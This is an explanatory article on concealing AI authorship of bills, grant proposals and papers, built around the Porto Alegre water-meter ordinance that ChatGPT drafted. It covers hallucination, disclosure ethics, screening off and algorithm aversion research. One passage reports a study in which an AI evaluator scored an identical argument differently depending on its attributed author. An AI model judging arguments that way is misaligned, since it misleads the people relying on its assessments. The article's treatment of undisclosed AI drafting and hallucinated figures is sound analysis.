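# Hiding AI authorship of policy and research proposals from decision makers

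## What it means to hide AI authorship from a decision maker

People who write bills, grant applications, scientific papers and board papers now often use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft them, and sometimes to supply the ideas as well. Hiding AI authorship means submitting such a proposal to a decision maker (anyone who can accept, reject, fund or enact it) in a way that conceals the AI's role. The opposite is disclosure, which means telling the decision maker what the AI did. The subject draws on the theory of argument, experiments about trust, and the rules of legislatures, funders, journals and companies.

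### The Porto Alegre water-meter ordinance

An early and unusually well-documented case comes from Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people. In 2023 residents complained to Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, that the municipal water and sewage department (DMAE) charged them to replace stolen water meters. In June Rosário used a single 49-word sentence to ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a municipal bill, of legislative rather than executive origin, that would forbid the charge. An undated document from the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, the city council, shows the prompt, ChatGPT's output and the revised wording side by side, so anyone can trace nearly every clause to its origin.

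ChatGPT returned eight articles and a justification in about 15 seconds. The draft added several rules to the one in the prompt. Owners had to report the theft at once. DMAE had 30 days to fit a new meter, and if it missed the deadline, the owner owed nothing for water during the time without a meter. DMAE could still bill an owner whose proven negligence had made the theft possible. According to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, which relays an interview in The Washington Post, Rosário had never thought of the deadline or the exemption from water bills. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* reports that he thought the exemption was a good idea and kept it "even though it wasn't mine".

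Rosário submitted ChatGPT's text on 7 June without changing a word. He had not noticed that the justification stopped mid-sentence, where the chatbot had hit its length limit. The council's drafting office did, and on 21 June his staff submitted a new justification, which ChatGPT had also written. The office then merged the articles into one new article of a 1987 law on water services and dropped a clause that let DMAE issue supplementary rules, but barely changed the substance. *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, states that the bill went to the vote exactly as ChatGPT wrote it, which is true of the text Rosário submitted but not of the one the council passed. The justification, however, went through nearly verbatim. Rosário (2023), in *PLCL Nº 010/23*, presented it to the council under his own name, without mentioning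 AI and with one of the chatbot's grammatical errors still in the closing paragraph.

The bill then went through the usual steps. In July the council's chief lawyer wrote in the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio Nº 713/23* (2023) that there was no legal obstacle. The Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023) records that the justice committee cleared it on 22 August by seven votes to none, with Rosário among the seven. The full council approved it unanimously in October. On 23 November the mayor, Sebastião Melo, signed it into law as the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023). Six days later Rosário revealed the secret on social media. Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* quotes his post, which celebrated a law "made exclusively by artificial intelligence".

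Press accounts differ on some of these details. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023), the full Associated Press report, gives a council of 36 and an October vote. A shorter version of the story says the ordinance passed "last week", which would mean late November. The council's own papers support the longer version. Attendance lists in the *Ata da Nonagésima Sexta Sessão Ordinária* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023) name 36 councillors, including Rosário, so the figure of 35 that also appears is the number of his colleagues. Councillors signed the final text, the *Redação Final* (Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, 2023), between 20 and 26 October, and the mayor signed the ordinance in late November.

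The council president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of ChatGPT's role from Rosário's post and at first called it a "dangerous precedent". He told the news outlet G1 that nothing in the law forbade it, but that more complex bills with other kinds of effects might follow. By the next day he had read more and changed his mind, deciding that the practice would be a trend, "unfortunately or fortunately". João Bosco Vaz, a veteran councillor, wanted the law revoked and thought Rosário should have spoken to his colleagues first. Rosário said some colleagues accused him of lying. In mid-2026 the same council approved guidelines for AI in the city administration that hold municipal bodies responsible for automated decisions, as Correio do Povo's *Vereadores de Porto Alegre aprovam diretrizes para uso de IA* reported.

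Rosário had kept quiet on purpose. He told Jeantet and Savarese that if he had revealed the bill's origin beforehand, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and residents would have risked losing a useful law merely because a machine wrote it. He also wanted to start a debate about AI in government, and he deliberately chose a dull subject that he thought would pass easily. He was in effect predicting that a bill that passed without dissent under a councillor's name would have failed under ChatGPT's. Researchers call this kind of loss a disclosure penalty. The Porto Alegre vote doesn't test his prediction, because the council never considered the bill knowing that ChatGPT wrote it. Sossmeier's quick change of heart is slight evidence against the prediction, though it is easier to accept a law already in force than one still awaiting a vote.

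### Fluent text and invented facts

GPT-3.5, the model behind Rosário's draft, is a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on a vast body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. A false sentence can be as probable as a true one, so an LLM can produce fluent, assured prose that contains invented facts, which is called hallucination. The rate varies greatly by model. Jeantet and Savarese reported that in 2023 the company Vectara found false information in about 3% of the document summaries from OpenAI's most advanced model and about 27% of those from one of Google's. Newer models have long since replaced both.

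The water-meter bill contained at least one claim that needed checking. In the bill's justification, ChatGPT wrote that the charge could be unfair because DMAE is responsible for the security of public property. Three months before the vote, the chief lawyer of the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre had filed an opinion saying that responsibility usually falls on the user, who has a duty to look after the meter. The opinion cites three state court rulings for this and adds that the city may shift the burden by law. It would be too strong to call ChatGPT's claim invented, since it can be read as a view of who ought to be responsible, but the justification presented it as fact.

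The 30-day deadline is a more telling example because it may be a sensible limit. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" Rosário said of the chatbot in the Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried. Elsewhere he supposed that ChatGPT had searched a database of laws for the best models, but the default GPT-3.5 did no such search. It generated a number that fitted the sentence. The figure therefore lacked provenance, a record of who or what produced it, from which sources and with what checks. DMAE could have told the council whether it could replace a meter in that time, but by Rosário's account the department never answered his request for help. A councillor who saw the number in a colleague's bill could reasonably assume that somebody had a reason for it.

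### How much the AI contributed

"Written by AI" can describe very different degrees of involvement. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that writers can use AI at every stage, from planning and finding ideas to drafting and revision. This section distinguishes four levels of involvement.

| Level | What the AI supplies | What the person supplies |
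|---|---|---|
| Language help | Corrections to spelling, grammar and flow | The ideas and the draft |
| Drafting | Most of the sentences | The ideas |
| Supplying ideas | One or more points of substance | The other ideas, and perhaps all the wording |
| Full authorship | The substance and the text | A topic or a goal, and a name to put on the result |

Language help is AI assistance. The other levels count as AI authorship because the AI supplied ideas or most of the text. These levels can't be strictly ranked by how much the AI contributed. For example, someone can take a central idea from a chatbot and write it up alone. The AI then contributed much of the thinking but little of the writing, and the finished text may show no sign that AI was involved.

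Rosário overstates ChatGPT's role when he says "exclusively." His constituents brought him the problem, and his prompt already contained the central rule, that DMAE may not charge for a stolen meter. ChatGPT supplied nearly all the original wording and several of the provisions, so it contributed ideas as well as drafting but was not the full author. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT earlier the same year to help write a bill on AI models and told people so. Global Voices quotes his estimate that ChatGPT got his office 70 percent of the way.

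Such percentages can mislead. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* describes a scheme that sorts AI contributions by type, amount and who took the initiative, and the water-meter bill shows why amount alone is not enough. ChatGPT suggested the deadline unprompted, and those few words put a new duty on a public agency. The drafting office rewrote most of the articles but changed very little of their effect. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) similarly argues that purpose matters, because correcting language, drafting and conceptual support have different implications for authorship and responsibility, and that current declarations of AI use are too vague to tell them apart.

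Nobody has drawn a sharp boundary between the levels. Albert, a panellist in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors, wanted authors to separate their own contribution from the AI's whenever the help was intellectual, such as generating an idea or developing a proof. The panel did not settle where minor editing ends and substantive help begins. The line is hard to draw because a chatbot that "improves the flow" of an argument may add a missing step, and the writer may not notice that the step is new.

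### Silence, false statements and blind review

An author can withhold a proposal's origin by saying nothing or by saying something false. An institution can withhold it through blind review, in which a known rule keeps the author's identity from the evaluator. To deceive people is, roughly, to lead them into a false belief on purpose. Of these three methods, only silence and false statements can do that.

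The simplest way to hide AI authorship is to make a false statement about it. An applicant might sign a declaration that no AI took part, or a consultant who is asked about a report might credit the staff with work that a chatbot did. Half-truths also hide AI authorship. Someone who admits only to help with grammar, when the AI supplied the central idea, understates the AI's role and leaves the reader worse informed than if they had said nothing.

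Whether silence about authorship misleads people depends on what they already assume. Rosário pointed out that councillors commonly copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and his own team would normally have spent days on a bill like this one. Nobody on the council can have believed that a sponsor personally writes every line, so not saying who drafted a bill would ordinarily mislead no one. But in 2023 his colleagues did assume that some person had drafted this one, and Rosário relied on that assumption because he thought the vote depended on it. Accusing him of lying is inexact, since neither the filed bill nor the press accounts contain a false statement from him about its origin. Still, leaving out the truth because it would probably change the decision deceives people in much the same way as a lie. The same silence would deceive hardly anyone in a council where everyone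 presumed that bills were written by a chatbot.

Blind review hides more than Rosário did, since the evaluator does not learn who submitted the proposal. But it deceives nobody about whose proposal it is, because evaluators know that the name is missing and why. The rule also binds every entrant, and an editor or grants officer can usually keep the names and hold an author to account afterwards. Suppose a funder invites researchers to send in anonymous proposals, and the reviewers assume that researchers wrote them. If an applicant submits a chatbot's proposal without saying so, the rule does not cover that omission, because the funder chose to withhold only names.

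### Whether origin should matter, and who may know it

People in the Porto Alegre dispute mixed two questions: whether a proposal's origin should affect how a decision maker judges it, and whether the decision maker has a right to know that origin.

Rosário has a strong case that a proposal's origin should not matter. A resident whose meter disappears gets the same relief whoever wrote the ordinance, and rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. But a council does not check everything it passes. Part of any proposal is testimony, which people accept on the speaker's word instead of checking it themselves, and for that part the source is evidence. A 30-day deadline from an engineer at DMAE would have deserved more trust than the same deadline from GPT-3.5.

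Decision makers can have a right to know that AI wrote a proposal whether or not its origin should count in judging it. Vaz's complaint that Rosário should have talked to the council first would hold just as well if the ordinance were faultless. Rosário reasoned that he was free to conceal the origin because it ought not to count. That follows only if a person who wants a proposal to pass may decide which facts the others are too prejudiced to hear. Blind review also guards against prejudice, but there the institution decides what to withhold and tells its evaluators so. Porto Alegre had no rule on disclosure in 2023, and legislatures that want one have to decide both whether AI authorship should count and whether it must be disclosed. Finegold had already decided both for himself. He told Jeantet and Savarese that he was in favour of legislators using ChatGPT to write bills "as long as it's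 clear".

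## When the origin of an argument bears on its merit

An argument has merit if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Neither condition depends on the author, so a reader who has checked everything can ignore whether a person or a chatbot wrote the argument, but few readers of a proposal check that thoroughly.

### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they accept or reject an idea because of an irrelevant fact about its origin. The usual example is August Kekulé, the chemist who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in Fallacy Files' online guide to fallacies, points out that the dream is not evidence for or against the ring. Chemists had to test the structure like any other. The entry adds that the origin of a premise can matter, especially if the premise is a historical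 claim, but the origin of the reasoning can't, because whether premises support a conclusion depends only on their content.

In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human rationality, defends much reasoning about origins. He describes the fallacy as presenting an idea's origin as if it settled the matter when other justifications exist. He considers origin a fair guide when there is no clear evidence of another kind, and he adopts a reader's name for its proper use, "the genetic heuristic". A machine origin can count in a claim's favour. For example, people who cannot search a chess position as deeply as the computer Deep Blue trust the move it recommends because they understand how the program works.

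Yudkowsky also says that people who discover late that a source was unreliable should doubt everything they took from it without concluding that it was all false. They should be very suspicious if every idea survives the review. A council that learns of a chatbot's part in writing a law already in force, as Porto Alegre's did, would follow this advice by going back to the claims that nobody had checked, rather than revoking the law at once or deciding that all was well.

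### How an argument screens off its author

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had explained why a good argument should displace the authority of whoever makes it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a man called Arthur hears two equally odd claims about rocks, one from a famous geologist and one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. At first, knowing only who made each claim, he gives the geologist's a probability of 90% and the boy's 10%. Then both give full technical arguments, which are equally good, and the references check out. If Arthur can follow the detail, the geologist now has a minor advantage at best. Credentials don't make arguments irrelevant in the same way. If two equally qualified physicists make claims and one argues better, that argument still gives more reason to believe the claim it supports.

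Statisticians call this screening off. Suppose a running sprinkler makes a pavement slippery with probability 90%, and it runs for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. Anyone who already has the arguments has little to learn from the experts' belief.

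Let H be the hypothesis that a proposal would do what it promises, A the argument for it, fully assessed, and S the source. Then

P(H|A,S) = P(H|A)

The left side is the probability of H for someone who knows both the argument and its source, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only the argument. If the two are equal, learning that a chatbot wrote the proposal should not change the reader's opinion.

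By Bayes' rule, learning that an argument A came from source S multiplies the odds on its conclusion H by P(S|A,H) / P(S|A,not H). The source is irrelevant exactly when this ratio is 1, which means that among arguments that look just like this one to the reader, the right and wrong ones are equally likely to come from that source. Ugly formatting usually meets this condition once someone has read the text. A record of inventing data doesn't, because real and invented figures can look identical. AI authorship may or may not meet it, depending on what the reader can check.

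Yudkowsky admits that nobody can fully escape reliance on authority. A better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser one considered won't reveal what that person missed. Some steps in an argument also rest on judgement that takes decades to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability theory from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and he writes that "algebra trumps authority".

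A commenter on the essay objected that people rarely state their whole case, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. This matters more when the author is an LLM. When an engineer skips a step, a reader can reasonably presume that some experience fills the gap, but an LLM that skips the same step may have nothing to fill it.

Readers also overestimate how much they have assessed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so that people feel they have an answer without having judged it. In the equation, A stands for an argument that the reader has assessed, which takes more than reading it. A councillor in that condition who read a fluent justification and found it convincing would wrongly think that the equation applied.

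### Ten claims, six of them checked

Suppose a proposal will work only if ten factual claims are all true. A reader checks six and finds them true. If unchecked claims from this source are wrong 2% of the time, the probability that the other four are all true is 0.98⁴, or about 0.92. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The text and the checks are the same in both cases, so the difference in probability comes entirely from the source, though this difference shrinks as the reader checks more claims.

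| Claims checked and found true | Probability that the rest are all true, at a 2% error rate | The same, at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Once all ten claims have been checked, the source no longer matters, provided that the checks were sound and the proposal doesn't depend on an unstated claim.

A reader who doesn't know the source can still learn something about it from the six checks. Suppose the two error rates seemed equally likely beforehand. The more careful source would get all six claims right with probability 0.89, and the less careful one with probability 0.53. After the checks, the odds are therefore about five to three that the source is the more careful one, and the probability that the other four claims are all true is 0.82. Learning the source would raise that probability to 0.92 or lower it to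 0.66, so anyone who hides the source denies the reader that correction.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the six claims were a fair sample. Readers tend to check what is easy to check, so the remaining four may be worse than average. But if errors cluster, any given four claims are more likely to have no errors at the same average error rate.

Knowing that a proposal is "AI-written" is also a poor guide to how many errors it contains. In Vectara's 2023 tests, one company's model put false information into about nine times as many summaries as another's. A careful applicant who traces every figure in a chatbot's draft to its source may well end up with fewer errors than a hurried expert working alone. The reader most needs to know who or what checked the four remaining claims, and knowing only that an LLM wrote them is a rough substitute for that.

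In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Michele Loi of the University of Milan turns this division into a rule for AI systems that evaluate arguments. The rule suits human evaluators equally well. Evaluators should ignore the source of anything they can inspect directly, such as a mathematical derivation, but consider it for anything they can't, because there the source is evidence. Most proposals contain both kinds of material, so evaluators should split them into parts and state for which parts they considered the source, to let others contest the split.

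Loi would also separate judgements of how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and how plausible it is that this source made the argument. AI evaluators seem to conflate these. A preregistered study that Loi summarises collected 2,976 ratings of six fixed policy texts under different names. One model, GPT-6 Sol, gave a national-security argument a mean rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. The same two names made almost no difference to its ratings of a civil-rights argument, at 0.742 and 0.721. Loi interprets the written assessments as showing that doubt about whether a group would have made an argument affected the score for the argument's strength. Scoring an argument this way is an example of the genetic fallacy, though the study can't establish that this mechanism produced the scores.

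Some facts about a source deserve weight. A claim can be more credible when the speaker stands to lose something by making it, as when a politician criticises their own party. Loi requires that the potential loss be real and that the speaker actually made the claim. Hidden AI authorship can undermine such an inference. If a water engineer publicly commits the department to replacing meters within 30 days, colleagues will blame the engineer for a bad estimate, but a chatbot that produces the same number faces no such risk.

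### Selection, or forty weak proposals

Even a reader who checks every claim sees only what the author chose to include. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, with both equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads, he writes, "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. It works out to 0.89 if the speaker chose those three flips beforehand, and 0.59 if the speaker picks any three heads to report whenever there are at least three. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 0.06.

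LLMs make it very easy to submit so many weak proposals that some pass by mistake. Suppose a panel wrongly passes 5% of weak proposals. Someone who submits 40 independent weak proposals can expect two to pass, and the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87. The panel judges each proposal as well as before, but its approval is now weaker evidence that a proposal is good. If the panel also passes 60% of good proposals, and good and weak proposals arrive in equal numbers, 92% of those that pass are good. If 40 weak ones arrive for every good one, only 23% are.

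Forty drafts from one model will resemble one another, so the author's real chance lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.87. The author can also select in private, by asking a chatbot to act as the panel and submitting only the draft that scores best. The panel then sees one proposal and no sign of the other 39. People could always do this, but each extra draft used to take them days. A limit on applications per person, such as the one at the US National Institutes of Health, restrains mass submission but not private selection.

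A reader can therefore have good reason to ask how a text came about even if every sentence in it is true. Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument as filtered. People who already know the best arguments on both sides learn little from the fact that an opponent gave only one side. A one-sided case is dangerous to someone hearing about the issue for the first time. Courts try to remove this danger by giving each side a motive to present what the other leaves out. A bill that passes without dissent has probably had no opponent with that motive.

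### Testimony with nobody behind it

The four unchecked claims in the example are testimony, and philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to accept testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main positions. Reductionists say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists say the hearer can believe the speaker by default, unless the hearer knows of a reason not to. Hiding AI authorship is a problem on either view. A reductionist panel bases its trust on the applicant's record, but that record doesn't show whether claims are reliable when a chatbot produced them and the applicant never checked them. A non-reductionist panel can trust the applicant until it has a reason for doubt, but the applicant is withholding information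 that may be such a reason.

A third position, the assurance view, is that a speaker who tells somebody something also guarantees it, and that this guarantee is part of what justifies the hearer's belief. An LLM's draft comes with no such guarantee. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops this objection in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong. Benson-Tilsen imagines two people who reach identical texts by different thinking, and argues that the thinking still matters once the reader has the text. People who assert something stake their reputation on it. Others can track how often they are right, ask them what a term means, and trace a rumour that two people repeat back to the one person who started it. An LLM's sentence, by contrast, is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Benson-Tilsen also complains that people usually say when they don't know the answer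 to a specialised question, but LLMs do this far less, so readers don't get a warning they are used to.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reaches a similar view, arguing that a model trained on human text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that such a model will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of a source or the facts that would defeat a claim. ChatGPT's 30-day deadline fits that prediction because it had the form of a water department's rule but was not based on the department's knowledge.

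Some cases in the Stanford article suggest that the missing speaker matters less than Benson-Tilsen thinks. In one, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist teacher accurately teaches evolution from the textbooks, and the pupils come to know something the teacher doesn't believe. In another, a United Nations commission with 47 members publishes a report in 2002 that makes a combined claim about population in three regions. No member had evidence for the whole claim before the report came out, yet readers can apparently learn it from the commission. Eavesdroppers are a particular problem for the assurance view, because someone who overhears a remark has received no guarantee but seems to have as much reason to believe it as the person it was addressed to.

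So people can gain knowledge from a source that doesn't believe what it passes on. But both the textbook and the report depend on reliable work. Without it, a hearer can believe something true and still not know it. In an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, Fred, who is normally reliable, makes up a story that Barney was at a conference all day, and the story happens to be true. Wilma believes Fred, but she doesn't know where Barney was. Similarly, councillors who accept an invented deadline that turns out to be workable don't know that it is workable.

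A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay used two imaginary posts to show the limits of the argument. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and readers can easily verify it. The other collects first-hand accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If an LLM had generated both posts, the number would still disprove the conjecture but the accounts would be worthless, whether or not readers could have detected the LLM.

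### Vouching for a machine's text

Several replies in the LessWrong discussion of *LLM-generated text is not testimony* point out that a person can vouch for what an LLM wrote. If someone posts a summary and says that an LLM wrote it and they reviewed it closely, the statement about the review is clearly human testimony. Another commenter agrees that passing off LLM text as one's own is bad manners, but argues that much the same applies to using a human ghostwriter, and that ghostwriters are just too expensive to have become a common problem.

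The person who submits a proposal can vouch for it, but that assurance is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Signing makes the signer answerable for all ten claims, but it doesn't make the four that the signer never looked at any more likely to be true. The justification Rosário signed for the water-meter bill stopped mid-sentence. The prospect of blame may make the next signer read more carefully, which is probably the main way vouching makes a proposal more reliable.

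Benson-Tilsen doubts that LLM text is useful to people who check it thoroughly, because once they have investigated any surprising claims in it, they could write something better themselves. A commenter answers that making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has. That seems right, especially for people writing in a second language. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes the text.

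Others reply that human authors also make mistakes. One considers recent LLMs more reliable than most people, because "human reliability is a very low bar to clear", and would cut the essay down to advice against citing dubious sources without checking them. But if LLMs are more reliable in some field, readers there should trust unchecked claims more on learning that an LLM wrote them. The origin would still matter, which is a reason to disclose it.

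Another commenter objects that caring about the process behind words would make ad hominem attacks good reasoning. This objection is fair for arguments that readers can check, but it fails for testimony. Fallacy Files makes the same distinction, noting that a liar's testimony deserves little credit but a liar's argument may still be valid.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems' reports of their own inner states, adds that people who rely on AI outputs to form beliefs already give them some weight as evidence. They should therefore evaluate those outputs as they evaluate other testimony, by subject, difficulty and track record. They can still judge a particular output to be poor. But a grant panel that drafts its own reports with a chatbot would struggle to justify rejecting a proposal because the applicant did the same.

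### Credit, responsibility and the ability to deliver

Decision makers usually judge more than a proposal's merit. They may also decide who gets credit, who will answer for the consequences, and whether the applicant can carry out the plan. AI authorship bears on each of these decisions differently.

Credit depends on origin by definition. One LessWrong commenter asks how to credit an argument that an LLM suggested and a person verified. Verifying the argument settles whether it is sound, but doesn't make the person its inventor. If a jury gives someone a prize for originality and the idea came from a chatbot, the jury has honoured the wrong party, however good the idea is.

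A person who submits an AI's idea without checking it can deserve all the blame for doing so, even if they deserve no credit for the idea. An LLM can't repay a grant or lose an election, so people and institutions have to answer for a proposal. Their duty is the same whether or not they disclose the AI's role, but disclosure helps an investigator find out which checks they skipped.

A proposer's ability to carry out a proposal matters greatly in some decisions and hardly at all in others. Once a council passes an ordinance on water meters, a city department must apply it, so the sponsor's understanding of water meters is irrelevant. A research funder, however, pays particular people to do the work they have described. Reviewers judge those people partly by the proposal itself, because until recently a clear account of a difficult method was good evidence that its author understood the method.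 An LLM can now write that account for someone who doesn't understand it. Suppose a plan has a 0.9 probability of being sound, but the applicant could carry out a sound plan only half the time. The chance of success is then 0.45, and reading the argument more closely won't reveal the applicant's weakness, though an interview or a look at earlier work might. Blind review deliberately withholds some of this evidence, so it is better suited to judging the plan than the people.

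### The dispute over dismissing AI-written arguments

In 2026 at least three writers coined almost the same name for rejecting an argument because a machine wrote it. The blogger rob137 called it "ad machinum" in January. The literary scholar Martin Puchner, in *Words, words, words*, proposed the "ad machinam fallacy" after several critics attacked one of his essays as written by AI. Puchner swore that he had written it himself, and admitted that he had made the same accusation against others. TALK2CLAUDE's *Argumentum ad machinam* (2026), a newsletter essay from June, discusses such rejections at greater length.

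TALK2CLAUDE accepts that people need to verify AI output, but objects to dismissing a text unread just because of its suspected origin. This is correct as a point about merit, and it follows from screening off. Origin can affect how much checking an argument needs, but it can't refute an argument that readers can check. The essay also makes a fair point about privilege. Readers seldom question the authenticity of a speech that advisers polished or a report that a research team drafted, so suspicion falls mainly on people who couldn't afford such help. But that unfairness could equally justify asking everyone to name their helpers.

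The advice to people accused of using a machine is less convincing. TALK2CLAUDE recommends that they never deny, excuse or justify it, because doing so concedes that authorship matters. That is reasonable for an argument anyone can check, but evasive for an unchecked figure. A reader who asks where a number came from is asking for evidence, and replying "does the argument hold?" doesn't provide it if the argument depends on that number.

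TALK2CLAUDE also grants that AI has made text quicker to write but no quicker to read, which matters more than the essay allows. An editor who has time to read only 50 of 500 submissions has to choose them by signs that are quick to check. If AI-written submissions are weaker on average, signs of AI may be sensible ones to use. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, give the example of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which reopened to submissions, claiming that it could tell human from AI-written stories well enough. An editor who filters this way commits no fallacy as long as they treat the rejected submissions as unread, not as wrong. A council or funder that has promised to consider every eligible proposal has less freedom to leave any unread.

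rob137 compares LLMs to compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Early compilers for the language C made mistakes, and programmers had to check their output. Today hardly anyone would reject software because a compiler generated it. But programmers stopped checking because compilers had built up a long record of being right, and a record is a fact about the source. The comparison suggests how AI authorship might one day count in a proposal's favour, and leaves origin as relevant as before. rob137 is equally critical of people who accept output merely because a model produced it, and reports that 45% of people think ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database. Rosário made a similar guess about the source of his bill. Anyone who believes this will trust a chatbot's unchecked claims too much even after full disclosure.

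Another defence of AI-assisted writing implicitly relies on origin. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) reports the writer Abi Awomosu's view that the use of AI matters far less than whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the analysis. But nobody can tell whose thinking shaped an analysis just by checking whether it is sound. Awomosu's test may be a good way to assign credit or assess a student, but as a test of merit it has the same fault as rejecting a text because an AI wrote it.

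Language Log's *Vitiation of argumentation by AI participation* (2026) describes academics who dismiss a paper if they notice any use of AI, even in collecting and organising material. This is hard to defend as a judgement of merit, since using AI to sort notes doesn't make a sound finding unsound. A commenter there suggests a better reason for concern. The commenter doesn't deny that AI can produce cogent content, but says that in serious writing, authors should disclose AI use just as they disclose their methods and sources. The comparison is apt because scientists describe their methods partly for readers who will never repeat the experiment but must still decide how far to trust it.

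## How people weigh advice they know comes from a machine

When readers are told that a machine wrote a proposal, some may trust it too little because of that, and others too much. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation for giving it more. They have found both, mostly in experiments with statistical formulas rather than LLMs.

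### Aversion after seeing a model err

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from the title of a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer for an MBA program. They read eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same facts.

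The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off each was. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then moved on to ten more applicants, with a $1 bonus for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. *An example data analysis*, a worked re-analysis of the original data, gives the number in each group who chose the model.

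| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of predictions | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Only their own | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| Only the model's | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

In the paid round, the model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles against their 27. Yet seeing the model make mistakes discouraged most people from using it, while seeing their own larger mistakes hardly changed their choice.

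People who saw both the model's and the human's predictions had the best evidence for choosing between them, and across the five experiments, 83% of them saw the model do better. Four of the experiments compared them with people who had never seen the model perform. In three of the four, even those who had seen the model do better were clearly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the other, the difference could have been chance.

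Two of the remaining experiments asked 1,446 people online to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. The effect persisted in another experiment, where participants chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so pride in one's own work can't fully explain it.

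Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. The model's average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10 implies a true rate of about 18%. People who had seen both the model's predictions and their own lowered their guess to 37%, which was closer to the truth. But they also overestimated themselves, guessing that their own predictions came that close 32% of the time when the participants' true rate was about 14%.

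### Appreciation of identical advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) kept the advice the same and changed only its label. In the paper's simplest experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their estimate. Half read that the figure was the average estimate of earlier participants, and the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only took an average. The advice was within a pound of the man's actual weight, 164 pounds.

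The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 20 pounds higher. When the advice was labeled as coming from a person, the average weight was 0.30, which would move this guess 6 pounds, to 149. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the average was 0.45, which would move the guess to 152, three pounds further.

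Both groups gave the advice too little weight. Averaging two people's guesses tends to cancel some of their errors, so someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually give it a weight of 0.5. An average of many people's estimates should get more weight than that.

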